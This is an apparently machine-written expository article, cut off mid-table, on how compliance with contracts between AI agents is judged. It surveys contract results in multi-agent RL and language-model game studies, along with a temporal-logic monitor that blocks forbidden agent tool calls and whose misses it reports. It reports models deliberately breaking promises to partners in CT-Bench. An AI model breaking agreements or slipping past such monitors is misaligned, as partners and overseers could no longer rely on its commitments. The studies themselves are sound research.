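# Judging Compliance with Contracts Between AI Agents

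## Why contracts between agents need a judge

An AI agent is a program that observes its environment and acts on it to achieve a goal. When agents with different goals share an environment, the group can end up worse off than necessary even if each agent does what is best for itself. For example, if self-driving cars all push into a crowded junction, they all arrive late. One remedy, taken from economics, is to let the agents sign contracts with one another. A contract here is an agreement that all parties accept and that attaches obligations or payments to their actions.

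A contract between agents changes their behaviour only if someone or something decides whether each party kept to it. The judge is the person, program or model that takes the contract and evidence of the parties' conduct and returns a verdict. Researchers who study these contracts often leave out the judge because their simulated worlds apply every contract automatically and with perfect knowledge. This rules out wrong verdicts, which can occur in almost any other setting.

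### A dilemma, and a contract that removes it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. In the smallest example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a version in which the payoffs are losses. In each cell below, the first number goes to the player who picks the row and the second to the player who picks the column.

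| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. Column faces the same payoffs. If both players reason this way, they get −2 each, although they would have gotten −1 each by both cooperating.

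Now suppose the two sign a contract with a single term: a player who defects pays 1.5 to the other.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Row defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

In the top left cell nobody defects and nobody pays. In the top right cell Column defects and pays Row 1.5, which takes Column from 0 to −1.5 and Row from −3 to −1.5. The bottom left cell is the mirror image. In the bottom right cell each player owes the other 1.5, so the debts cancel and both stay at −2.

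Against a cooperating partner, Row now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Against a defecting partner, it gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now better by 0.5 in both cases, so it is the dominant action. Any transfer above 1 would also make cooperation dominant, because defection was originally worth 1 more. A transfer of 0.8 would leave defection ahead by 0.2.

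Both players have a selfish reason to sign, because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Neither has to trust or care about the other. Any payment goes from one player to the other, so the contract adds no outside reward, and neither player pays if both cooperate.

### What a formal contract guarantees

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell study agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust their behaviour to the numerical reward that follows. The general model is a Markov game, which can last many steps. At each step, all agents act at once, each collects a reward that depends on the environment's current state and the actions, and the environment moves to a new state.

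A formal contract in such a game is a function that sets a transfer θᵢ(*s*, *a*) to each agent *i* for every state *s* and combination of actions *a*. The transfers for any given state and combination of actions sum to zero. Agent *i* receives its ordinary reward plus θᵢ(*s*, *a*). Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The transfers apply from then on unless an agent vetoes the contract, in which case the agents play the original game.

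The central theorem of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* is that if this extended game is fully observable and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium among self-interested agents is jointly optimal, meaning that the agents earn the highest total reward the environment allows. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans from which no agent could gain by departing alone at any point in the game, including points the game never reaches if everyone follows the plans.

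The agent proposing a contract does best by choosing the joint plan with the highest total reward. The contract can make any agent that departs from this plan hand over more reward than it could gain by departing, so every agent follows the plan once all have signed. The proposer can then use further transfers to keep all the reward beyond what the others would have had by refusing. A plan with a lower total would leave the proposer with less.

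"Jointly optimal" therefore describes only the total payoff, not how it is divided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the total from −4 to −2. A proposer could add a term requiring the other player to pay it 1 whenever both cooperate, along with a heavier penalty for defection. The proposer would then get 0 and the other player −2, which is what the other player would get with no contract. The theorem applies to this contract as well as to one that splits the gains evenly. It depends on only one agent having the right to propose, and that agent takes the gains.

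A later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), extends a weaker form of the result to partly observable environments. A richer set of contracts still leads to higher welfare there, but the guarantee of full optimality requires full observation. Haupt and colleagues also tested the method with learning agents, in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a common resource. *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (Christoffersen, 2024) lists larger numbers of agents as future work. Others have begun to automate the drafting of contracts. For example, *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) searches for contracts with an optimisation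 method that treats feasibility as a separate objective.

### Contracts between language-model agents

Large language models are not trained from scratch on one game, so it was unclear whether they would draft sensible contracts, sign them and respond to the changed incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far, comparing contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation.

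The experiments used four social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The others are a three-player Public Goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pool; the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices; and a Trust Game between an investor and a partner who may keep the returns. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played against one another in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

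A contract in *CoopEval* lists one whole number for each action. A positive number is the amount that a player who takes the action collects from the others, and a negative number is the amount that the player pays them. Every player drafts a contract, the players choose among the drafts by approval voting, and the winning draft takes effect only if all of them sign. Requiring every signature has a theoretical basis, since Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005, as Tewolde and colleagues recount, that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

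The comparison covered three other mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Under reputation, players meet new partners and see those partners' records. Under mediation, players may let a third party choose their move. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates. For the right-hand column, Tewolde and colleagues ran a 1,000-step simulation of a population in which models that earn more become more common.

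| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | not available |
| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 0.227 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

On their own, the models nearly always defected, except for the oldest, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gain, more than any other mechanism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff rose from 1.097 to 1.843, where 2 is full cooperation, and it reached 2.000 after selection. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times and warn that results for single match-ups may not be statistically significant. The aggregate results are more reliable because they rest on more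 than 50,000 decisions.

The drafts varied in quality. In the Public Goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. In the Trust Game, the rate was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. A signed contract could also hurt a party badly. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 point every player receives if all defect, while Qwen averaged 1.776, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays. The spread around Claude's average is very wide (±0.624), and Tewolde and colleagues attribute its losses to Claude being "overly nice". But transfers sum to zero, and any payoff above the cooperative one must come at another player's expense.

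Their theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the one for formal contracts with a single proposer. Cooperation under a contract is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in their games, but so is the outcome in which all players refuse to sign and then defect. No player gains by signing alone, because a lone signature changes nothing. The models seldom reached that outcome. In most settings, at least one draft won every player's approval in 70% to 90% of cases, and players then signed the winning draft at even higher rates.

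None of these results involves a contested fact. A model in *CoopEval* submits probabilities for its possible actions, a program draws one action from them, and the same program looks up the payment for that action. The score of 0.801 is thus a result for contracts whose terms leave nothing to interpret and whose judge never misreads an action. (*CoopEval* does use a language model as a judge, but for another purpose: GPT-5.2 sorts the players' written reasoning into categories such as reciprocity or risk aversion. It has no say in who pays.)

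### The assumption that nobody can break the contract

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell are explicit that their framework has no concept of "breaking" a contract. An agent that defects under the 1.5 contract is choosing a different cell of the second table, not cheating, and the environment applies the payment every time. Christoffersen describes the arrangement as a binding modification of all the agents' objective functions, which fits because the agents simply play a game with different payoffs after signing.

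The function θ serves as a reduced form of judge in this setup. It maps the state and the agents' actions to a payment, and in doing so determines who departed from the plan. It does this correctly because its inputs are true. The theorem relies heavily on this, since θ can punish only the deviator if it receives the complete state and the actions of every agent.

The lookup no longer works when some of this information is missing. Suppose several agents harvest from a common stock under a contract that limits each to a fixed amount, and the only measurement is the size of the stock at the end of the day. If the stock is too small, somebody took too much, but the measurement may not reveal who. Only some breaches are detectable deviations, which can be traced from the resulting state to one agent. The finding of Haupt and colleagues on partly observable environments does not remove this difficulty,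 because the transfers in their model remain binding. Their finding concerns which contracts are available and does not cover what happens when somebody applies a contract to the wrong agent.

The other difficulty is interpreting the contract's wording. A formal contract is a function or program that fixes the payments for every state and action it covers, but a natural-language contract is written in ordinary words that somebody must interpret before applying it. If the harvesters promise to "go easy on the stock while it is low", a perfect record of every harvest does not settle whether one of them broke the promise, because somebody must still decide what counts as low and what counts as going easy.

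In both situations the verdict can be wrong. A breach is conduct that violates the contract, whether or not the judge notices it. A wrongful breach verdict is a finding of breach against an agent that complied, and a missed breach is a finding of compliance for an agent that did not. Under the 1.5 contract, if both players cooperate and the judge wrongly finds Row in breach, Row pays 1.5 on top of its loss of 1 and ends at −2.5, which is worse than the −2 it would have had with no contract.

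### Judge, monitor, enforcer and mediator

The environment in a formal contract performs several functions in one step. These functions are worth naming separately once the environment no longer has perfect information.

| Role | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The agents' conduct, as far as sensors or logs reach | Evidence |
| Judge | The contract and the evidence | A verdict: complied, breached, or cannot yet be judged |
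| Enforcer | The verdict and the consequence that the contract attaches to it | A transfer of reward, or another consequence |
| Mediator | The parties' permission to act for them | Actions on the parties' behalf |

The judge can return a third value besides compliance and breach, because the evidence may be incomplete or the deadline may not have passed. If an agent has promised to restore a stock by the end of the week, the judge cannot reach a verdict on Tuesday. A lookup function cannot leave a case undecided in this way, because it produces a payment at every step.

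In game theory, a mediator makes moves for the players who delegate to it, whereas in everyday English a mediator helps two sides settle a quarrel. The players in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments knew in advance what each mediator would do, depending on how many players delegated. A well-designed mediator cooperates on behalf of everybody if everybody delegates, and defects on behalf of those who delegated if somebody held out. An agent that has delegated its move can't break a promise about that move, because the mediator makes it. Mediation therefore requires no verdict on conduct, but the agents must give up control. GPT-4o and Qwen often declined to delegate, which is how Tewolde and colleagues explain why mediation scored below contracts in the mixed population.

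Repetition and reputation also require judging, but they spread it among the players. Before an agent can punish another for defecting, it has to decide that the other agent defected. This is trivial in *CoopEval* because each player receives an accurate record of recent rounds. Tewolde and colleagues remark that in a reputation system, all the other players have to judge a dispute between two players correctly. A contract with a designated judge gives the task to that judge alone, which makes the judging easier to inspect but means that a single fault affects every party.

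Separating the roles also helps find what went wrong. Suppose Row defects under the 1.5 contract and no payment reaches Column. The monitor may have recorded a cooperative move, in which case even a flawless judge would have cleared Row. The judge may have had the right record but misread the contract. Or the verdict may have been correct but the enforcer could not collect, perhaps because Row had nothing left to pay. Column ends up with −3 in all three cases, but better logs would help only in the first and clearer terms only in the second. The third calls for something like a deposit that Row hands over before play begins.

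## How judges work in the systems built so far

Researchers have built judges mainly inside games, and the designs differ in how much the judge has to do. In the earliest design described here, an agent cannot break its contract. In later designs, agents can break their promises or word them so loosely that someone has to decide what they cover.

### From blocked actions to penalties

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies three reinforcement-learning agents in a small game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, it must either give one of these chips to another player or throw one away. After 15 turns, no player has chips of its own colour left, and the player holding the most chips wins a payoff of 1, which tied players share.

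In Gifting, giving a chip away only helps a rival, so self-interested players discard everything and tie for 1/3 each. Two players who swapped chips would beat the third and get 1/2 each, but either of them could do better by accepting a gift and giving nothing back. Agents that learned without contracts soon stopped giving chips. The total payoff is always 1, so anything an alliance gains comes from the third player.

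Hughes and colleagues first gave the agents a contract channel. At each timestep, an agent could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two agents' offers matched, the contract became binding, and the environment let each of them take only the action it had promised. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two reached the two-way draw and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and discarding became less common.

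In this design, the program checks only whether two offers match. After that it has no conduct to assess, because an agent that has signed no longer controls its move, much like an agent that delegates to a mediator. Hughes and colleagues call this way of enforcing a contract "heavy-handed and invasive". It also works only for promises that fall due immediately, whereas many real contracts give a party some time to perform.

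Their second design therefore allows breach. After signing, an agent has six timesteps to take the promised action. If it fails, it receives a reward of −1. Once an agent has kept or broken its contract, it can sign another.

The program now acts as a simple judge. It receives the contract, a true record of the agent's actions and a count of the timesteps. An agent is in breach if it reaches the deadline without taking the promised action, and has complied once it takes that action. Before the deadline, the program cannot reach a verdict on an agent that hasn't acted. The program doesn't have to interpret any wording, because the contract names an exact action. The consequence of a breach is also simpler than the 1.5 payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Hughes and colleagues describe only a deduction from the breaching agent's reward, with no compensation for its partner.

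The penalty is so heavy that an agent would gain nothing from a breach, even one that turned certain defeat into an outright win, because it can score at most 1 in a game. This caused a problem in training. Agents act almost at random at first, so they break most of the contracts they sign and are penalised. They could learn to keep their contracts, but refusing to sign also avoids the penalty and is much easier to learn, so they would stop offering contracts before they could perform them reliably.

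Hughes and colleagues got around this by sometimes forcing the agents to sign during training. The program picked a random contract between two agents that were free to sign, and made each offer it with probability at least 0.5. The agents first learned to sign contracts in which both promised to discard. Later they learned that contracts to exchange gifts earned more reward, and they formed two-player alliances even in test games without forced signing.

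The agents still gave fewer gifts than under the blocking design. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because agents sometimes broke their contracts, which left some of the original fear and greed in place. The judge had perfect information and a fixed rule, so the shortfall came from the agents. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a promise backed by a penalty is worth less to its recipient than one the other side cannot break.

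### A judge for promises in ordinary words

The Gifting contracts could name only single moves from a short list. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) let agents write contracts in ordinary language. The agents played Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and place blocks. The researchers adapted an agent called Voyager, which chooses its actions by prompting a large language model. They removed its automatic curriculum and its library of skills, and added a stage for negotiating contracts and another for judging them.

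The agents exchange messages until both accept a contract. They then act in the game, and each agent repeatedly revises its policy using its own feedback and the judge's. If the judge wrongly tells an agent that it broke its promise, the agent may change behaviour that was correct, so a judge's mistake here could do more than misdirect a payment.

One of the test scenarios, Double-Vein, has a deposit of iron and diamonds. An iron pickaxe can mine the diamonds, but not a stone one. The two agents, Gizmo and Glitch, value the ores differently. Each of the 12 pieces of iron is worth 4 emeralds to Gizmo, and each of the 6 diamonds is worth 5 to Glitch. If each agent mines the ore it values more, Gizmo gets 48 emeralds' worth and Glitch gets 30, a total of 78.

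The first offer already divided the labour this way, and the agents spent the rest of the negotiation discussing how much Gizmo should pay Glitch. Yocum and colleagues published the full exchange on their project page. The totals below follow from the agents' stated values.

| Offer | Gizmo pays | Gizmo's total | Glitch's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
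| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second, accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

When Glitch considered the offer of 10, it mistakenly added the payment to its own total without subtracting it from Gizmo's. It then proposed 14 and claimed that this would leave the two with equal amounts, although it would have put Glitch 10 ahead. Gizmo caught the error. In the final round, Glitch argued that diamonds take extra effort to mine, and Gizmo agreed to pay 2 emeralds more than an even split required.

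The signed contract has two terms. Gizmo will mine all the raw iron and Glitch all the diamonds, and at the end of the scenario Gizmo will transfer 11 emeralds to Glitch. A judge needs to know much more to apply this contract than it does in Gifting, because the first term covers everything the two agents mine over a whole episode. The contract has no penalty clause and doesn't specify whether Gizmo still owes the 11 emeralds if Glitch leaves some of the diamonds in the ground or takes some of the iron.

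Both Double-Vein contracts that Yocum and colleagues present led to the best possible joint result, because each ore went to the agent that valued it more. Without a contract, the agents divided the ore as selfish players would, and their combined total was lower.

The other scenario, Cleanup, resembles the shared stock in the previous section. Players collect from giant mushrooms, which regrow only while a nearby river contains fewer than seven blocks of slime. One contract kept each agent on a single job, and a second made them swap jobs regularly. The agents produced more under either contract than without one, but swapping jobs took time, so total production was higher under the first.

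These results show better outcomes with a contract and a judge together, so it is hard to know how much the judge contributed. An agreed plan can help by itself. In *Use Your Words*, Schiavone gave language-model agents written contracts but no judge. Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The version with extended reasoning cooperated with or without a contract. The ordinary version reached steady cooperation only with a contract, although nobody checked whether it kept its promises. In a three-player game about sharing out cash, groups with a contract cooperated immediately and earned 25 to 30 points out of a possible 40.

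Schiavone's experiments are small, and he calls the lack of any way to verify compliance a large limitation, which a judging model could address. They are still a useful comparison for the Minecraft results because, if some models follow a signed plan without supervision, a rise in total reward could come from the plan, the judge or both. Yocum and colleagues do not report on their project page how many mistakes the judge made, which would help separate the two effects. Yocum (2024), in a thesis of the same title, describes the experiments as preliminary.

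### Two ways to judge the same negotiation

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) presents CT-Bench, a test environment in which the judge's work is easier to isolate. Two players, P-Red and P-Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Entering a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. P-Red starts with 14 red chips and P-Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips.

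A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it still holds, and a player that fails gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that follows it keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70. Two such players score 140 together, and Wyse and colleagues divide the players' actual total by 140 to get a normalised joint reward.

The experiment used 80 boards. On 20 of them each player can finish alone, on another 20 neither can finish without the other's chips, and on the remaining 40 only P-Red can finish alone. Each of six models from 2025 played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish.

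In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for a certain number of each other's moves, but these promises are not binding. A player can later refuse to pay, or may have run out of the right chips. Contracts add a firmer commitment. Before anyone moves, the players can exchange up to eight messages to agree which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf. Wyse and colleagues use a large language model, Qwen-3-235B, as the judge in two different ways.

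In the first system, the judge turns the negotiation into a structured record before play starts. Each entry lists a square, the chip's giver and receiver, and its colour. Both players see the record and must accept it. A program then enforces the record during play. When the receiver tries to enter a listed square, the program uses one of the giver's chips for the move.

In the second, the judge keeps the whole conversation instead of a compiled record. Every time a player proposes a move, the judge rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If the judge decides that it does, the chip changes hands as it would under a compiled contract. If not, the player has to use its own chip.

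Wyse and colleagues reproduce a negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 that shows how much the judge has to interpret. P-Red first offers to pay a red chip on a square that is blue. Its next offer includes a red chip for the goal, which is green. P-Blue points out the mistake and proposes six corrected terms, which P-Red accepts. When P-Red repeats them, every "I give you" becomes "you give me" and vice versa, because P-Red is now the speaker. To apply this agreement, the judge has to discard the abandoned offers and keep track of who each pronoun refers to.

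With a compiled contract, the judge does this reading once, and the players can check the result. If the judge records the wrong square, either player can reject the record before anyone loses a chip. Under the natural-language contract, the judge repeats the reading at each proposed move, and Wyse and colleagues describe no step at which a player can challenge its answer. The players also have no agreed summary to consult. The judge can, however, look at everything the players said, including details that a list of squares would leave out.

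Wyse and colleagues tested another compiled contract, in which players promise each other between 0 and 20 points for reaching the goal. It requires very little judging, because the program only needs two numbers and the players' final positions.

### What the contracts changed

The compiled tile contract raised the average joint reward to 0.89, from 0.77 without a contract. The natural-language contract averaged 0.75, which is not clearly different from playing without a contract because the 95% confidence intervals (about ±0.03 each) overlap. However, the results differed between models.

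| Model | No contract | Compiled tile contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The three models that traded best without a contract all did worse with a natural-language one, and the three that traded worst all improved. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but Maverick's fall from 0.97 to 0.77 and Qwen-3-235B's rise from 0.66 to 0.81 are well outside it.

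Wyse and colleagues' explanation fits this pattern. On boards where neither player can finish alone, each needs two chips from the other. The contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, whether compiled or not, so the players usually had to make further arrangements during the game. They proposed 3.0 of these per game and accepted 1.4 when the contract was compiled, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted when it was in natural language. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games with compiled contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language ones.

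The models' written reasoning also supports this. When a model turned down a trade under a natural-language contract, it cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under a compiled one. The models apparently treated a partial agreement as complete. Wyse and colleagues found the same effect in a version of the game where players swap chips directly. In that version, on boards where both players need help, the joint reward was 0.93 without a contract and 0.64 with a natural-language one.

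The score of 0.75 is therefore a poor measure of the judge. The two tile contracts differ both in when the judge reads the negotiation and in what the players see afterwards, and the explanation concerns the players. Giving the players a confirmed summary while the judge still ruled from the conversation would separate the two effects.

The advantage of contracts that reduce to programs is also narrower than Wyse and colleagues suggest when they conclude that such contracts consistently do better. The points contract is just as exact as the compiled tile contract, yet it scored 0.78, almost the same as no contract. Much of the tile contract's advantage may come from rewarding the partner for particular squares, whereas a promise of points only gives the partner a general reason to help.

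Enforcement mattered most when one player was unreliable. In a separate set of games, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When GPT-4.1 moved first and there was no contract, Qwen kept none of its 31 promises to pay for a move, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points. GPT-4.1 averaged 22.8 points with a natural-language contract and 54.0 with a compiled one. Schiavone's agents managed without a judge because they mostly did what they had agreed to. Against a partner like Qwen-3-30B, a plan alone would have helped very little, and the gains came from the automatic transfer of chips.

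These figures are somewhat uncertain because every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each type of contract. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, the share of games in which both players finished varied by 10 percentage points for natural-language contracts and by about 3 or less for compiled ones. The ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

### Three errors in 1,155 approvals

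Wyse and colleagues also checked the natural-language judge. It approved 1,155 moves as covered by a contract, and 3 of those approvals (0.26%) were wrong. In all three cases, the judge confused a square with a nearby one that the contract mentioned. In one, it approved P-Blue's move to (2,0), although the contract covered only (2,1) and (2,2).

The published error rate of 0.26% counts only wrongly approved moves. It leaves out moves that the contract covered but the judge refused, because it is calculated only from approvals. If the judge had also wrongly refused 50 covered moves, it would have recognised 1,152 of 1,202 covered moves, or about 96%, and the published error rate would be the same. Wyse and colleagues give no rate for wrongly refused moves.

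The missing figure concerns wrong refusals, which do more harm than wrong approvals. A wrong approval takes one chip from a player who never promised it, and that player loses 5 points if it reaches the goal. After a wrong refusal, the player who was promised a chip has to use one of its own. Contracts mostly cover squares of a colour that player has no chips for, so it probably can't. Unless it finds another route or gets its partner's help in some other way, it never reaches the goal and loses its whole score, up to 70 points.

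Some indirect evidence suggests that wrong refusals were uncommon. In the version of the game where players swap chips directly, on boards where both players needed help, they made about 2.6 moves under contract per game, whether the contract was compiled or in natural language. A judge that often refused covered moves should have lowered the natural-language figure. But the comparison assumes that the players promised each other the same number of squares in both conditions, and a modest number of refusals might not show up in an average.

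The task also made a contract in ordinary words easy to judge. The players had instructions to negotiate square by square, so the judge mostly had to match the coordinates of a move to coordinates in the conversation. A promise to take little from a shared stock while it is low would not give the judge anything as definite to match.

### Applying a term and finding a breach

The CT-Bench judge decides whether a term applies to a move that a player is about to make. A court usually decides after the event whether somebody failed to do what they promised. The court's task requires more information, even when the contract is the same.

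If a contract says that P-Red will pay for P-Blue's move to (2,0), the judge needs only the contract and the move when P-Blue proposes it. The judge answers yes or no, and after a yes the program transfers the chip without asking P-Red. Because P-Red cannot break its promise, the judge never has to consider whether it did.

Without the automatic transfer, a judge would have to decide after the game whether P-Red kept its promise. If P-Blue never tried to enter (2,0), P-Red owed nothing. If P-Blue did try and got no chip, the judge would have to find out whether P-Red refused or had run out of red chips, and whether the contract treats these differently. The judge might also have to decide whether P-Blue had already broken a promise of its own. The answers depend on the history of the game as well as the contract's wording.

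The errors also have different consequences. A wrong answer about whether a term applies puts one chip in the wrong place or blocks one move. A wrongful breach verdict penalises an agent that complied, and a missed breach lets an agent keep what it gained by defecting. The figure of 3 in 1,155 does not measure how often either of these breach errors occurs. The judge that Hughes and colleagues built decides on breach, but only for exact actions that it observes perfectly. The Minecraft judge has a harder task because it must apply terms written in ordinary words to conduct spread over a whole episode.

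CT-Bench does penalize one kind of failure. If a player owes a chip for a square under a compiled contract and doesn't have it, the player's score immediately drops to 0. A program can detect this by counting chips, without the language model. The score is 0 whether the player misjudged how many chips it would need or deliberately spent them, even though the missing chip was worth only 5 points.

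Deliberate breaches are common elsewhere in the game, where players make non-binding promises to pay for a partner's moves. Without a contract, players did not fulfil an average of 32% of these promises, and the rates under the two tile contracts were similar. When Qwen-3-30B played against a copy of itself, it did not fulfil 94% of its promises, and each time the player that had promised to pay kept its chip. Wyse and colleagues count unfulfilled promises but do not punish them.

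## Turning the terms of a contract into a test of compliance

To decide whether an agent broke its contract, a judge has to compare what the contract requires with what happened. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract ω as a function C^ω that takes a trajectory, or full record of events, and returns 1 if the record satisfies the contract and 0 if it violates it. If a caterer has promised two pizzas every other week, a record scores 1 if it shows two pizzas in each of those weeks and 0 if any delivery was short.

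A caterer with a sensible plan can still fail to meet the contract because ingredients spoil or shipments arrive incomplete. Sajja and colleagues therefore define compliance for policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions, as well as for records. A pair of policies complies if it satisfies the contract with probability at least 1 − ε. They set ε at 0.05, so a compliant pair may still break the contract in up to one run in twenty.

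A judge usually sees only one run. It can apply C^ω to the record, but it can't tell from one short delivery how often the caterer's plan would have failed. The right verdict on an unlucky caterer depends on what it promised. A caterer that promised the pizzas took on the risk of spoilage and is in breach, but a finding of breach may be wrongful if it promised only a plan that would nearly always produce them.

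C^ω also tests both parties at once, so a score of 0 does not identify the party at fault. Sajja and colleagues add a separate check for each party in each week and record who violated the contract first. The order matters if the contract allows one side to stop performing after the other's violation. A customer that withholds a payment in week 7 may be in breach, or may be entitled to withhold it because of a missed delivery in week 6.

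### Verdicts before the record is complete

C^ω needs the whole record, but a judge often has to rule while the parties are still performing. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system for doing this. It checks tool calls, which are requests that a language-model agent sends to outside software, for example to issue a refund.

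A contract in ContrAgent consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. Both are formulas in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, the formula "always (refund → eventually confirmation)" requires a confirmation at some point after every refund. After each event, a program updates the formulas without using a language model and gives the contract one of three values.

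- **Failed:** the agent has violated the guarantee, and nothing it does later can repair this.
- **Idle:** the assumption has failed permanently, so the guarantee no longer binds the agent.
- **Active:** neither has happened.

A duty that has not yet arisen counts as active, not idle. A contract combining several of the refund rules in Xiao and colleagues' paper illustrates the values. It assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The agent guarantees that it will get approval before any refund, refund no more than $42 and send a confirmation after each refund.

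| Event | Value | Position of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The session opens | Active | It may not issue a refund yet |
| The agent gets approval | Active | It may refund up to $42 |
| The agent refunds $40 | Active | It owes a confirmation |
| The agent sends the confirmation | Active | It owes nothing, but could still break a rule |
| The session ends | Active | It complied |

If the agent had tried to refund $50, the value would have become failed immediately, and ContrAgent would have blocked the call before any money moved. If the agent had refunded $40 and never sent a confirmation, the value would have stayed active until the session ended and only then become failed, because the agent could still have sent the confirmation at any point before the end. With a deadline, a missing action can be judged a breach as soon as the deadline passes, which is why the six-timestep limit in Gifting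 allowed the program to find a breach in the middle of a game.

"Active" means "cannot yet be judged" during a session and "complied" at the end. "Idle" also counts as compliance, but only because the agent's promise was conditional and the condition was not met.

The definition has an awkward consequence for contracts between two agents, because idle takes priority over failed, whichever happened first. Suppose Row's promise assumes that Column performs. Row breaks its promise on Monday, and Column stops performing on Tuesday in response. Column has now violated the assumption, so Row's contract ends as idle and Row is not found in breach. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if an assumption depends on later events, blame stays provisional until the record is complete. A drafter could avoid the problem by limiting the assumption to what Column did before Row's duty fell due.

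ContrAgent was tested on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. It correctly stopped the agent from completing 98% of forbidden tasks, up from 32% without it, and completion of permitted tasks barely changed (91% to 90%). A second language model that checked every call also reached 98%, but it blocked so much that completion of permitted tasks fell to 24%. These figures come from one underlying model, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

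The tests did less well on recorded sessions from 23 models. They caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe sessions, although for 19 of the models they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe ones. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential input to the tests, a record of whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the catch rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the remaining misses came from rules their contracts did not cover.

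### "Gizmo will mine all the raw iron"

The Minecraft contract between Gizmo and Glitch shows how much a drafter has to decide. Its first term says that Gizmo will mine all the raw iron and Glitch all the diamonds. The deposit holds 12 pieces of iron, and a judge with a full record can count how many each agent mined. Here are three tests that the words about iron could support:

- **Test A:** Gizmo has mined 12 pieces by the end.
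- **Test B:** Gizmo has mined 12 pieces by the end, provided that Glitch takes none.
- **Test C:** Gizmo has mined every piece that Glitch did not take.

| What happens | Test A | Test B | Test C |
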